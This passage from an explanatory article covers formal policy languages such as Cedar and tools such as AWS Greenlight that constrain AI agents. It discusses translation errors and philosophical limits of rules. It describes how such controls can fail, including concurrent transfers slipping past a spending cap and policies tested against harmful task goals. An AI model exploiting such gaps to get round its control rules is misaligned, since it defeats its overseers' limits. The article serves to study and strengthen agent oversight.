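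Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien's detailed policies than without them. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks, the difference was between one and five tasks, depending on the model. On 20 longer tasks with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with a policy and 45 without one. Tiffany and colleagues also examined whether the AgentDojo policies allowed any of 949 combinations of a task and a harmful goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of them, and lists of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%.

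Translation errors caused many of the lost tasks. The model that writes the policy receives the request and the tool descriptions but not the data. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked a change to a "standing order" for rent because the bank's records stored it as a one-time payment.

### Adoption in late 2026

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in a sealed-off environment. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its policies specify which directories an agent can read and write, which user account it runs under, and which programs can reach which network addresses. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, announced in November that these policies would move to Cedar. One reason is that a program can always determine whether a new Cedar policy permits anything the old one did not (comparing Cedar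 policies is decidable). The others are that Cedar is an open standard and offers a route to rules about sequences.

AWS presented Greenlight as a preview in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a process in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past calls. A solver then flags conflicts and unintended access, and people approve the result. Dickson says the rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and the solver searches possible orders of calls for one that breaks a rule, though it cannot settle every question. This search would restore some of the analysis that Dogwood's users give up.

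LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to use Greenlight to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from agencies, investors and banks. Delta Air Lines has similar plans. Because these are still plans, they are better evidence that companies want formal rules than that the translations are accurate. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Ruba Borno of AWS as saying that customers can write their rules in plain language. Dickson points out that at most companies, the policies are scattered among documents in folders, the memories of a few long-serving employees and unrecorded exceptions.

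### How to find errors of translation

One method is to translate the same sentence several times. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* describes an approach in which a language model produces several formal versions and a solver tests whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, the program shows the user a question that brings out the difference. For the car, the question might be, "Should a window that is open only 10% close too?" The driver can answer without reading formal notation. But the method can't detect a misreading that all the versions share. A model that judges the draft can make the same mistake too, especially if it comes from the same family as the model that wrote it, as in Mondl and colleagues' system.

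Companies can also test rules against old records. Before a company accepts a change to its rules, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the change would block. If hospital staff find a proper delivery among them, the rule is too strict. Rules that are too lax are harder to detect this way, because the records of a well-run ward contain few calls that a rule should block, so staff would have to invent some.

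Reviewers also need to know where each rule came from. Mondl and colleagues label every Cedar rule with the policy paragraph or line of code that it translates. A nurse can then compare each rule with its source and notice paragraphs that have no rule. Inclezan's framework similarly shows policy writers which sentences caused a conflict.

Some errors appear only in unusual circumstances. In an example from InfoQ, a policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up *requests*, it denies the third because the total would be $6,000. If it adds up *responses*, meaning completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. The two rules differ by one word, and an English instruction not to transfer more than $5,000 doesn't specify which to use. Testing transfers one after another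 would not reveal the difference, so the tester has to think of trying several at once.

### Words without fixed boundaries

All these methods assume that a sentence has a correct translation. Amazon Science notes how hard it is for groups of people to agree on what their rules mean, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that in some cases the meaning is not yet settled. His example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words their open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they would want in the ones they didn't foresee. Similarly, the hospital's word "patient" covers someone asleep on a trolley, but perhaps not a visitor who has just fainted.

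A designer can still set a precise threshold, as the car maker did at 20%. The assistant then closes a window that is open 21% and leaves one at 19%, which is arbitrary but harmless, and drivers know what to expect. For other rules, no threshold works. In the CBINEWS article, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda contrasts a limit on refunds, which a finance department can set as a number, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers, which a person has to interpret. For such words, the hospital can write formal conditions for the clear cases on either side and have the robot ask about the rest. Hart also thought it sensible to leave some questions open until they arise.

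Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. For example, some citizens might want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule probably wasn't meant to keep it out. If Fuller is right, it is not enough for a robot to ask about unclear words, because it would find nothing unclear about the truck and so wouldn't ask. This is a good reason to let people overrule the robot, but it does little to justify dropping the rule, since the memorial can wait until somebody grants an exception.

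Moral particularists make a broader claim, that no finite set of rules captures moral judgement. The argument, which Jonathan Dancy has done most to develop, runs roughly as follows:

1. A fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library.
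2. A moral principle would have to state that a certain fact always counts in the same direction.
3. So there are no true moral principles, and good judgement cannot consist in applying them.

The second step is doubtful. A principle can include its own conditions, as in "return what you borrowed unless the lender stole it", and a defeasible rule allows other rules to supply exceptions. Particularists reply that the list of exceptions never ends. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answer that people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if the cases had no pattern in common. But people may be able to learn a pattern without being able to write it down. A language model may learn the pattern from examples and store it in billions of numbers. Those numbers would be a finite description, but a nurse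 could not use them to check a rule.

Brad Hooker replies that people who live together need to trust one another to act predictably, and someone who decides every case afresh is hard to predict. Predictability matters even more with a robot that works unsupervised. A nurse who backs out of a patient's room with a trolley relies on the robot driving slowly in the corridor. A fixed speed limit will sometimes delay the robot for no good reason, but the nurse can depend on it without knowing how the robot evaluates each case.
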